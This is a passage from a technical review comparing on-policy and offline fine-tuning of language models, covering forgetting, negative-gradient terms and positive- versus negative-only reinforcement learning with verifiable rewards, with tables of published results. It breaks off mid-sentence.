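In *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four objectives, which cover all four cells of the square from the start of this report.

| | Positive-only | With a push-down term |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | Supervised training on GPT-4o's correct answers | SimPO: the same correct answers, paired with another model's wrong ones |
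| **On-policy** | REINFORCE with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one | GRPO |

They measured accuracy on new chemistry questions, average accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks (from common-sense reasoning to programming), and the KL divergence from the starting model. They ran each method with many hyperparameter settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each could reach, because a method can avoid forgetting by learning nothing.

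GRPO and 0/1 REINFORCE, the two on-policy methods, had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, while SimPO's trade-off resembled that of supervised training. The on-policy methods also reached a given accuracy with a much smaller shift in KL than the offline methods. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data protects old abilities and that negative gradients are not the critical factor.

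The similarity between GRPO and 0/1 REINFORCE is weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline identity already predicts much of it. These runs drew 64 responses per prompt and took at most two passes over each batch, so they stayed fairly close to the conditions where the identity holds. The appendix to *RL's Razor* notes that replacing rewards with advantages does not change the direction of the expected gradient. The two methods should therefore have caused similar amounts of forgetting, whether or not push-down is useful in general.

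No mathematical identity predicts the similarity between SimPO and supervised training, so the offline row is more informative. But SimPO was an unfavourable test of push-down because its wrong answers came from an external model. Many of their tokens were probably unlikely under the model being trained, and the squeezing effect is strongest for such tokens. An arm that used the starting model's own wrong answers would have separated the harm of unfamiliar negatives from the effect of offline push-down.

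SimPO also changes more than the sign of one term. The loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues write it, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_+\mid x)-\log\pi(y_-\mid x)-1\big),$$

so a pair's gradient has weight $\sigma(1-M)$, where $M$ is the margin. A pair that already has a margin of 10 gets a weight of about 0.0001, whereas supervised training would go on raising its correct answer. They chose SimPO because simply raising the likelihood of one answer and lowering that of the other was unstable, the same trouble that led earlier researchers to thresholds and gates.

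### The nearest correct policy

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many policies solve a new task and on-policy training finds one close to the starting model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the starting model $\pi_0$ gives A with probability 0.3, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.6. Keeping only the correct samples gives a policy with A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. This policy has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of any with perfect accuracy, $-\log 0.4=0.92$. Training on a supervised dataset in which every answer is B also leads to perfect accuracy, but at a divergence of $-\log 0.1=2.30$.

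Their theorem models training as repeatedly conditioning the current policy on success and then fitting the model to the result. Under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy, this process converges to the perfectly accurate policy nearest the starting model. The fitting step uses a forward KL and only correct answers. Repeated positive-only training can therefore keep a model close to where it started without a term that lowers the probability of wrong answers.

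The theorem also requires each fit to be exact, or nearly so, whereas policy-gradient training takes one small step and samples again. In the example with free logits, the average step raises the logit of a correct answer by $\eta p_i(1-s)$, where $s$ is the success rate, so A's logit rises faster than B's. After enough small steps to reach 99% accuracy, the model answers A about 95% of the time and B about 4%. Its divergence is then 1.02, while the minimum for that accuracy is 0.86. This is still much smaller than the divergence of the policy that always answers B, but training has moved the model further than necessary and concentrated probability on the answer that was already more likely.

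To test whether distance explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A quadratic curve in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model runs. (The theorem concerns the opposite direction of the KL, which did nearly as well in the toy task, at 93%.)

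On the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also computed the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the original model, drew labels from it, and trained on them with the ordinary supervised loss. This training used neither on-policy samples nor a push-down term, but it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so a well-chosen target could replace both in limiting forgetting.

### One mode, two modes

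Chen and colleagues instead began by asking why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. If reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, one might expect it to abandon old behaviour faster.

The experiments modelled a policy as one or two bell curves on a line. The ideal policy had an "old" curve centred at −3 with 75% of the probability and a "new" curve centred at 3.5 with the other 25%. Each run continued until overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, and forgetting was measured as the loss of overlap with the old curve.

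| Starting policy | Forgetting, forward KL | Forgetting, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One curve, at −3.2 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two curves, at −3.5 (75%) and 0.5 (25%) | 0.12 | Little |

A single curve can't cover both the old place and the new one, so it has to move away from the old place, though minimizing the forward KL leaves slightly more probability there. With two curves, minimizing the reverse KL moves the small curve from 0.5 to 3.5 and barely changes the old one. Minimizing the forward KL stretches the small curve and also takes probability from the old one.

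Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-curve policy. That seems plausible, since a pretrained model can already do many things, but the simulation doesn't isolate the KL direction because it changes the data along with the loss. The forward run drew its data only from the new curve, so none of its samples trained the policy to keep the old one. The reverse run drew from the policy itself, which still produced old behaviour most of the time. This setup is a fair picture of common practice, in which people fine-tune on new-task data alone.

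The runs also used different learning rates: 0.15 for the forward run that forgot and 0.01 for the reverse run. At 0.01, the forward run forgot less but failed to learn the new curve. In the main simulation, the new curve started 3 units from its target. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6 units, the reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

### Similar forgetting, different gains

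They then trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, and an arithmetic puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that produces a given number. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training set, including mathematics and safety tests. The supervised arm used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The REINFORCE arm had no advantage estimator, so with rewards of 0 or 1, only correct responses contributed to the gradient.

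In the table, the first number in each cell is the gain on the target task and the second is the drop elsewhere, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| | Instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
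| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE usually caused little forgetting, and limited learning doesn't fully explain this. On arithmetic with Qwen, it gained slightly more than supervised training and lost nothing on other tasks, where supervised training lost 29 points. In that case, training on fresh samples was enough to prevent forgetting, even without negative gradients.

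GRPO gained more than REINFORCE in all six comparisons, and eight times as much on arithmetic with Llama. These runs updated the model immediately after sampling, so stale data and clipping can't explain the gap. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't explain much of it either. With only five responses per group, the division multiplies the average update by 1.7 to 2.0 at any success rate from 1% to 99%. This hardly changes the relative weight of easy and hard prompts, and the Adam-type optimiser would cancel most of a uniform increase.

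Noise is a better candidate explanation, since a baseline can reduce it. If noise is the cause, GRPO's negative weights did help the model learn, but in a way that barely shows up in the forgetting scores. This comparison supports the noise explanation but does not establish it, because a learning rate that suits GRPO may work poorly for REINFORCE.

Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO. The trade-off between gain and forgetting stayed similar, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. The explicit penalty is therefore not the main reason that GRPO forgets little.

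### How fresh the samples have to be

Training on a model's own text did little to prevent forgetting when the text stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and ran supervised training on them for two epochs. When trained on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Lowering the learning rate reduced this kind of forgetting but also limited improvement on the target task, even with more epochs.

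This is hard to reconcile with the account in *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are samples from the nearest perfectly accurate policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting. But the trained model didn't end up near that policy. Its $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Raising accuracy from 50% to 99% while keeping the correct answers in their original proportions would require a divergence of only 1.6. Perhaps the model memorised the responses it saw, since five samples represent a distribution poorly.

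Refreshing the training data prevented most of the extra forgetting. In a variant called Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote new responses at the start of each epoch, and supervised training used only the correct ones. On instruction following and general knowledge, two Qwen models trained this way were at least as accurate on the target task as when they were trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's responses, and they forgot little or no more than with GRPO. Training continued until the accuracies matched, which took more rounds. The loss had no push-down term, and the samples were up to an epoch old.

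Supervised training on responses from a reinforcement-learning run also works fairly well. Chen and colleagues found that training on GRPO's samples produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning enables MLLMs learning Novel Tasks Stably* (2025) reports a similar result for models that read both images and text. Its supervised training used correct responses collected while reinforcement learning taught a model jigsaw puzzles, and it taught the new skill quickly while preserving old knowledge. The final loss in these supervised runs had no push-down. However, the GRPO run that produced Chen and colleagues' data did use push-down, which may have helped shape the responses.

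KL divergence was also less closely related to forgetting in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. On general knowledge, the small Llama model diverged more when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's responses than on its own (48.4 against 39.3), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

### Selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, studied a harder setting, in which one model learns seven visual question-answering tasks in a row. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best accuracy during the sequence to its final accuracy. The drop was 10.4 points with supervised training, 2.3 with GRPO, and 2.1 with RLOO (REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline).

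Lai and colleagues credit selective updating for the difference, although Shenfeld and colleagues describe the Lai paper as crediting negative examples. If all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO doesn't change the model. Supervised training still pulls the model towards the dataset's answer, even if the model already answers correctly or the question is far too hard for it.

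Their account is closer to the on-policy one than the dispute suggests. When the model always answers a question correctly, REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards and no baseline raises the likelihood of every sampled answer, so a single batch changes the model. Averaged over batches, these changes cancel because the expected gradient of the log-likelihood is zero, which is also why a baseline doesn't alter the expected update. When the model never answers a question correctly, there is no update with or without a baseline. On-policy sampling therefore limits the average update to questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, and adding a baseline extends this limit to each batch. This would explain why REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's zero-advantage rule, also caused little forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' runs.

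There is little direct evidence for selective updating. Lai and colleagues compared training on questions that the starting model sometimes solved with training on those it never solved. Training was stable on the first set and degraded on the second, but they measured training accuracy, not forgetting. They then filtered out questions that the model failed in every trial before GRPO training began. Forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, whereas it should have fallen or stayed the same if those questions only added noise. Some of the discarded questions would presumably have become solvable later, so the filter also removed useful practice.

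The three studies fill different parts of the square.

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, positive-only | Stronger model's answers | Stronger model's answers; starting model's correct answers | Dataset answers |
| Offline, push-down | SimPO | None | None |
| On-policy, positive-only | 0/1 REINFORCE | 0/1 REINFORCE; refreshed each epoch | None |
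| On-policy, push-down | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO, RLOO, ReMax |
| Forgetting measured on | Six unrelated benchmarks | Tasks outside the training set | Earlier tasks; general benchmarks |

Lai and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of fresh sampling from that of push-down because it has no positive-only on-policy arm. Their supervised runs also used ten times the learning rate of their reinforcement-learning runs, and each result comes from a single run. They did rule out written reasoning and the KL penalty as explanations for performance on the seven tasks, since removing either from GRPO left average accuracy within a point of the original. However, training without the penalty became unstable and needed several restarts.

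The results for one of their methods, ReMax, are a reason not to treat on-policy data as sufficient. ReMax, which uses the reward of the model's greedy answer as its baseline, lost only 3.8 points on the seven tasks. But on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, it fell from 47.5% to 35.4% when the prompt asked for written reasoning, while GRPO rose slightly to 48.3%, even though both methods trained on fresh samples with a push-down term.

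### Why forgetting doesn't settle the cause of the gains

Forgetting depends on how training changes the model's behavior on prompts outside the target task, whereas the on-policy puzzle is about how well the model does on the target task. A cause can affect one without affecting the other. For example, a model that never changes has perfect retention but doesn't improve on the target task.

In both Lai and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training learned new material better than GRPO but forgot more of the old. After Lai and colleagues' full sequence, supervised training had higher accuracy on the last two tasks, at 62.2% against GRPO's 41.3% on pathology questions and 58.2% against 54.2% on synthetic scenes. In Chen and colleagues' instruction-following runs, supervised training on a stronger model's responses gained more than GRPO on both models in the table.

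Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment is more relevant to gains, because it also measured accuracy on the target task. Both on-policy methods were more accurate than the offline ones, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help without a push-down term. But the reward in the chemistry experiment was based on whether an answer was actually correct, whereas preference training usually relies on graded scores from an imperfect reward model.

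A bias towards solutions near the starting model helps most if one of them is good, but it can be an obstacle if the best solution is far away. In Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length task, for example, PPO on average stopped short of a distant optimum that offline DPO reached.

The KL results could explain why online training had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence in Tang and colleagues' preference experiments. If on-policy training reaches a given reward with a smaller shift from the starting model, it will do better at any fixed distance from that model. This would not by itself explain the higher peaks that their online runs reached, because offline training was free to move further.

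## Training on only successes or only failures

The preference experiments barely tested what push-down adds once the samples are fresh. Researchers training models on math and programming have tested this directly, because a program can check the answers. A math solution is rewarded if its final answer matches the known one, and code is rewarded if it passes a set of tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

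A yes-or-no check also marks each response as right or wrong regardless of the others in the batch. With a reward model, by contrast, a response that scores 3 is a positive example if the others average 2 and a negative one if they average 5. The check therefore lets researchers sample responses from the current policy and update on only the correct ones, only the incorrect ones, or both. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced this split in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

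### Two halves with the same average update

Let $s$ be the model's probability of answering a given prompt correctly. Under Zhu and colleagues' definitions, positive-only training minimises $-s$ and negative-only training minimises $1-s$. These losses differ by a constant, so with fresh samples both kinds of training have the same average update.

This is the baseline identity again. If a correct response gets weight $w_+$ and a wrong one gets $-w_-$, the update is the same as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of

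$$b=\frac{w_-}{w_++w_-},$$

and a step size multiplied by $w_++w_-$.

| Method | Weight if correct | Weight if wrong | Equivalent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | $+1$ | $0$ | 0 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of $\pm1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | 0.5 |
| GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation | $1-s$ | $-s$ | $s$ |
| Weighted-REINFORCE, described below | $+0.1$ | $-1$ | 0.91 |
| Negative-only | $0$ | $-1$ | 1 |

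Any difference between the two halves must come from something the average leaves out, possibly noise. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using one of two methods. Positive-only training makes whichever method the model happened to use more likely. These changes average to zero but add up like a random walk, and a method that becomes rare tends to stay rare because the model seldom samples it. Negative-only training changes nothing here because there are no failures. On a problem the model never solves, only negative-only training makes random changes.

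Clipping is another candidate, because it stops increases and decreases at different limits. Zhu and colleagues also use a loss that divides each response's contribution by its length. The average positive-only and negative-only updates then differ by the gradient of the average of $1/\text{length}$, so positive-only training favours shorter responses.

### Pass@k

Pass@$k$ is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@$k$ for large $k$ measures roughly what share of problems the model can solve at all. The two can rank models differently. For example, if model A solves one of two problems 90% of the time and never solves the other, while model B solves each 30% of the time, model A has the higher pass@1 but model B has the higher pass@$k$ for large $k$.

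| Attempts, $k$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 50% | 94% |

Researchers draw $n$ responses to each problem, count the correct ones, and estimate the chance of at least one success with the formula given earlier. With 2 correct out of 8, pass@4 is $1-\binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4}=1-15/70$, or 79%. Using the observed success rate of 25% directly gives $1-0.75^4$, or 68%, and this method underestimates pass@4 on average.

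### One attempt and many

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. They tested it on other MATH problems and on contest questions from AIME 2025 and AMC23. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
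| Negative-only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, negative-only training did about as well as the other methods, even though it never directly raised the likelihood of a correct response. This is roughly what the shared average update predicts. The methods' results differ more with many attempts. On MATH, the positive-only model was already behind the untrained model at four attempts, while the negative-only model could still solve everything the untrained model could.

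It is less clear whether negative-only training extended that reach. Its pass@256 equals the untrained model's on MATH and AMC23, and its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 is one problem out of 30.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy during training, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed near its starting level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. In their explanation, negative-only training moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, and its updates stop once the model stops making errors.

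The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B. This model can write out long reasoning in a "thinking" mode, which was switched off for training and testing. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the original model scores with thinking switched on. Positive-only training produced no improvement. So lowering the probability of wrong answers can greatly improve even pass@1, at least when training only has to bring out an ability the model already has.

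Weighted-REINFORCE, the proposed compromise, trains on both correct and incorrect responses but multiplies the weight on correct ones by 0.1. On MATH it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts up to 64. By the formula above, the reweighting doesn't change the direction of the average update, so its advantage should also come from noise, clipping or length.

Performance declined noticeably when negative-only training ran for hundreds of steps, but Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem. The comparison with PPO and GRPO also isn't perfectly even, because those two had a small KL penalty and the one-sided runs had none.

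### Sharpening and exploration

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split on three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B-Base, and a Qwen model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also trained on both successes and failures with DAPO, a version of GRPO that has a higher upper clipping limit and skips prompts whose responses all get the same reward.

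They measured two things in the generated text. "Sharpening" is the share of short word sequences that had appeared in earlier correct responses, and "discovery" is the share that had never appeared before. Positive-only training had the most sharpening and negative-only the most discovery, with DAPO in the middle both times. Positive-only training also made responses shorter, while negative-only training made them longer. (The loss in this paper has no division by response length, so the length term above can't be the reason.)

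Discovering new responses doesn't always help, because they can be nonsense. On Qwen3-8B-Base, negative-only training eventually produced garbled text and made no steady progress. Positive-only training also failed on this model, shortening its responses until it guessed answers without any reasoning. On the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, either type of training alone damaged reasoning, though negative-only training did better on held-out problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, improved with either type alone, and DAPO improved it more.

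These runs may have been a harsher test of one-sided training than the earlier study. They took 16 update steps on each batch instead of four, so more of the updates used stale samples. This can't explain the differences between the three models, because all three used the same setting.

Next, they varied the relative weight of correct and wrong responses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving correct responses half the weight of wrong ones worked best on the validation problems. Weighted-REINFORCE gives them only one-tenth the weight, but it still beat DAPO on average for all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points.

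A more fine-grained experiment varied the penalty on particular tokens in wrong responses. Penalising likely tokens more heavily raised entropy, while penalising unlikely ones more heavily lowered it. The four-response calculation predicts this pattern, since lowering the probability of a rare option mostly raises the probability of the most likely one. Penalising negative samples therefore promotes exploration only through their likely tokens, and a model's own samples contain many of these.

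### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that discarding failures reduced accuracy only slightly, which would be surprising if the model learned mostly from them. Their positive-only method, RAFT, is a form of rejection sampling in which the model writes four responses to each problem and training raises the likelihood of the correct ones. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses on stale samples. They tuned each method separately and measured average single-attempt accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

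| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of $\pm1$ | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. It differs from RAFT by handling stale samples properly, and on both models this change raised the score more than pushing down the probability of failed responses did.

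RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first. It slowed after about 100 iterations, once its entropy had collapsed, and GRPO then overtook it. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that negative samples keep the model exploring. Yet raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the entropy of the positive-only Llama run steadier and improved its later results. This suggests that the clipping rule caused at least some of the collapse, and that push-down isn't the only way to reduce it.

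Xiong and colleagues next tested which failures do harm. When every sampled response to a problem is wrong, plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all of them. Dropping those problems gave the largest improvement in the Llama experiments. Neither dropping problems with only correct responses nor dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helped much on its own. GRPO skips both kinds of problem, and they conclude that this filtering accounts for most of its lead over REINFORCE.

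The noise account fits this well. At a success rate of 10%, all four responses are wrong 66% of the time, and lowering their probability gives the model no information about what would be right. One result doesn't fit. Subtracting each problem's average reward also cancels the update on problems where every response is wrong, but that variant drifted further from the starting model and did not earn more reward.

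### Wrong answers with right steps

Most wrong solutions contain some correct steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must count the odd primes below 30. The model lists the primes and explains the method correctly, but then leaves out 29 and answers eight instead of nine. GRPO lowers the likelihood of every token in that response, including the steps it shares with correct responses.

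To measure the damage, they took questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, recorded the change in the likelihood of the correct responses, and then reset the model. Some correct responses barely gained likelihood and others lost it. Removing the negative part of the update made most of them gain far more. The questions that improved least tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. This is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found in DPO, and it occurred even though the responses were freshly sampled. A later analysis, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), derives a similar condition for models that use search tools, showing that the harm grows when wrong responses resemble correct ones or are unlikely under the model.

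With push-down removed altogether, so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained only on correct responses, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. A single AIME problem accounts for about half of that gap, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Deng and colleagues beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons by sparing from push-down only the tokens in wrong responses that most reduce the likelihood of correct ones.

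Near misses may also be the most useful failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The two results are compatible if the model benefits from training on the few tokens where a near miss goes wrong and is harmed by training on the many other tokens.

Together, these papers show the effect of adding push-down to training on fresh samples, a comparison missing from the preference experiments. All scores are for one attempt.

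| Model and test | Positive-only | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 74.1 | 76.3 | +2.2 |
| The same model, AIME 2025 | 11.6 | 10.3 | −1.3 |
| The same model, AMC23 | 62.6 | 61.7 | −0.9 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three tests | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, three tests | 27.6 | 28.4 | +0.8 |
| Deng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five tests | 39.8 | 41.1 | +1.3 |

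These differences are small compared with the gains from training itself. They exclude the models on which positive-only training failed, such as Qwen3-4B, and Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, where GRPO gained far more than positive-only REINFORCE. The effect of push-down on fresh samples ranges from nearly irrelevant to decisive, and nobody has a reliable way to predict it.

### Checks that can only prove failure

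Many real checks are reliable in only one direction. For example, a program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may still have one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this asymmetry by comparing the results of such checks with the true answers. The table shows the results for responses from Qwen3-4B.

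| Task and check | Rejected responses that are wrong | Accepted responses that are wrong | Wrong responses that the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests programs, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO programs, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Logic puzzles, format and domain rules | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics, the model checks itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

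Rewarding the accepted responses would thus reward many wrong ones. Their method, NOPO, updates only on rejected responses and limits the push in two ways. The first is a loss borrowed from work on making models forget unwanted text:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the DPO loss with the chosen response removed. It lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with weight $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.54 once the log-likelihood has fallen by 10 and 0.01 once it has fallen by 50.

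The second limit multiplies the update by the share of the 16 responses to that prompt that the check accepted, so there is no update if the check rejected all 16. NOPO therefore uses the accepted responses only by counting them. Its initial weight on a rejected response is the same as subtracting the group's average reward would give.

Xu, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the incomplete checks and scored them with complete ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@16 for Qwen3-4B was 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO, 50.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 52.9% with NOPO. The comparison between methods depends on the number of attempts, as these results for CodeContests show.

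| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO scored more than ten points higher than NOPO on a single attempt (pass@1), even though its training had rewarded some faulty programs. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the untrained model's. GRPO is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one answer, though someone who can test hundreds of candidate programs would do better with NOPO.

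In theory, wrong programs that pass the tests can also still gain probability when training uses only the clean half of the labels. With fresh samples, penalising rejected responses raises the check's acceptance rate, on average in the same direction as rewarding accepted ones would. Yet the share of accepted CodeContests programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO, while it rose with GRPO. The fading loss, the greater variety of responses and the weighting of prompts could all have contributed. In an ablation that supports the weighting, NOPO reached a pass@16 of 19.5% on TACO, compared with 18.4% for plain negative-only training, and the gap was wider on three benchmarks outside the training data.

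The main results were measured on the same problems the models trained on, although training never used the complete checks. Transfer to new programming benchmarks is better evidence. After training on CodeContests, average pass@16 on three other benchmarks was 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% without training. Negative-dominated runs could also become unstable, so Xu, He and colleagues used the last checkpoint saved before entropy began to diverge. Where the check caught few errors, as in Olympiad mathematics, NOPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 0.9 points on one model, and NOPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the other.

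### How much depends on Qwen

Every negative-only result above comes from a Qwen model or one built on Qwen. Zhu and colleagues chose these models for their strong reasoning and list the choice as a limitation. The choice matters because training that only lowers the probability of wrong answers doesn't specify what should replace them. A model already trained on a lot of mathematics is likely to produce a good alternative, but another model may not.

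Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that negative-only training helped one Qwen model but harmed or failed to help two others, so the model family alone does not predict whether such training will help. The model that benefited had extensive reasoning data in its pretraining.

Chen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also trained Llama models, but neither group tried training on only failures. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, REINFORCE with equal weights on successes and failures scored below even basic RAFT on Llama but above it on Qwen. This would make sense if pushing down failures needs a strong starting model. But that Llama model was also smaller and solved fewer problems at the start, so more of its groups would have been entirely wrong. And on Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, GRPO beat positive-only REINFORCE by more on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than on a Qwen model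 of similar size. A failures-only run on a capable model from another family would help separate these explanations. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### From checked answers to preferences

A preference-tuned model usually has to produce one good response, so pass@1 is the closer analogue of its win rate. This weakens the case for push-down, whose clearest benefits appear over many attempts. Varied responses are still somewhat useful during training, because an online method can only learn from differences between the responses it samples.

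The split between successes and failures doesn't transfer cleanly to learned rewards, which have no natural zero, so "failure" has to mean something like "below average for this prompt". A group of four responses then includes at least one apparent success even if all four are poor, and at least one apparent failure even if all four are good. GRPO's filter removes only groups whose rewards are all tied, and graded scores almost never tie, so GRPO would train on such groups. Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals show what can happen when the "failure" is a good response. Requiring a minimum gap in reward before training on a group would be a rough substitute for the filter.

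Reward models also make errors in both directions, so their low scores may not meet NOPO's requirement that rejections be almost always right. Some parts of preference tuning have one-sided checks, such as a required format, a length limit or a banned phrase, and negative-only training seems better suited to those than to general helpfulness. Zhu and colleagues leave open how their methods would behave with graded rewards.

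None of these experiments repeated the split between successes and failures on fixed data, either. The loss-based explanation of the on-policy advantage requires push-down to add more on fresh samples than it does offline, but these experiments measure only what it adds on fresh samples.

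## A model's own responses as the rejected examples

A mixed design between offline and on-policy training takes its chosen responses from people or a stronger model and its rejected responses from the model being trained. Sequence-level unlikelihood training took its bad examples from the model's own text in 2019. In preference tuning, anyone with a set of good answers can sample a probably worse answer to each prompt from the model, without paying for comparisons. The design should also weaken the squeezing effect, which is strongest for text that the model would rarely write. If on-policy training works by making the model's own mistakes less likely, mixed pairs should recover most of its gain.

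### Random responses and bad ones

Much depends on whether the rejected response is a random sample from the model or one that a check has found to be bad. Take the random case first. At the first step of DPO every pair has a weight of one half, so the average update is

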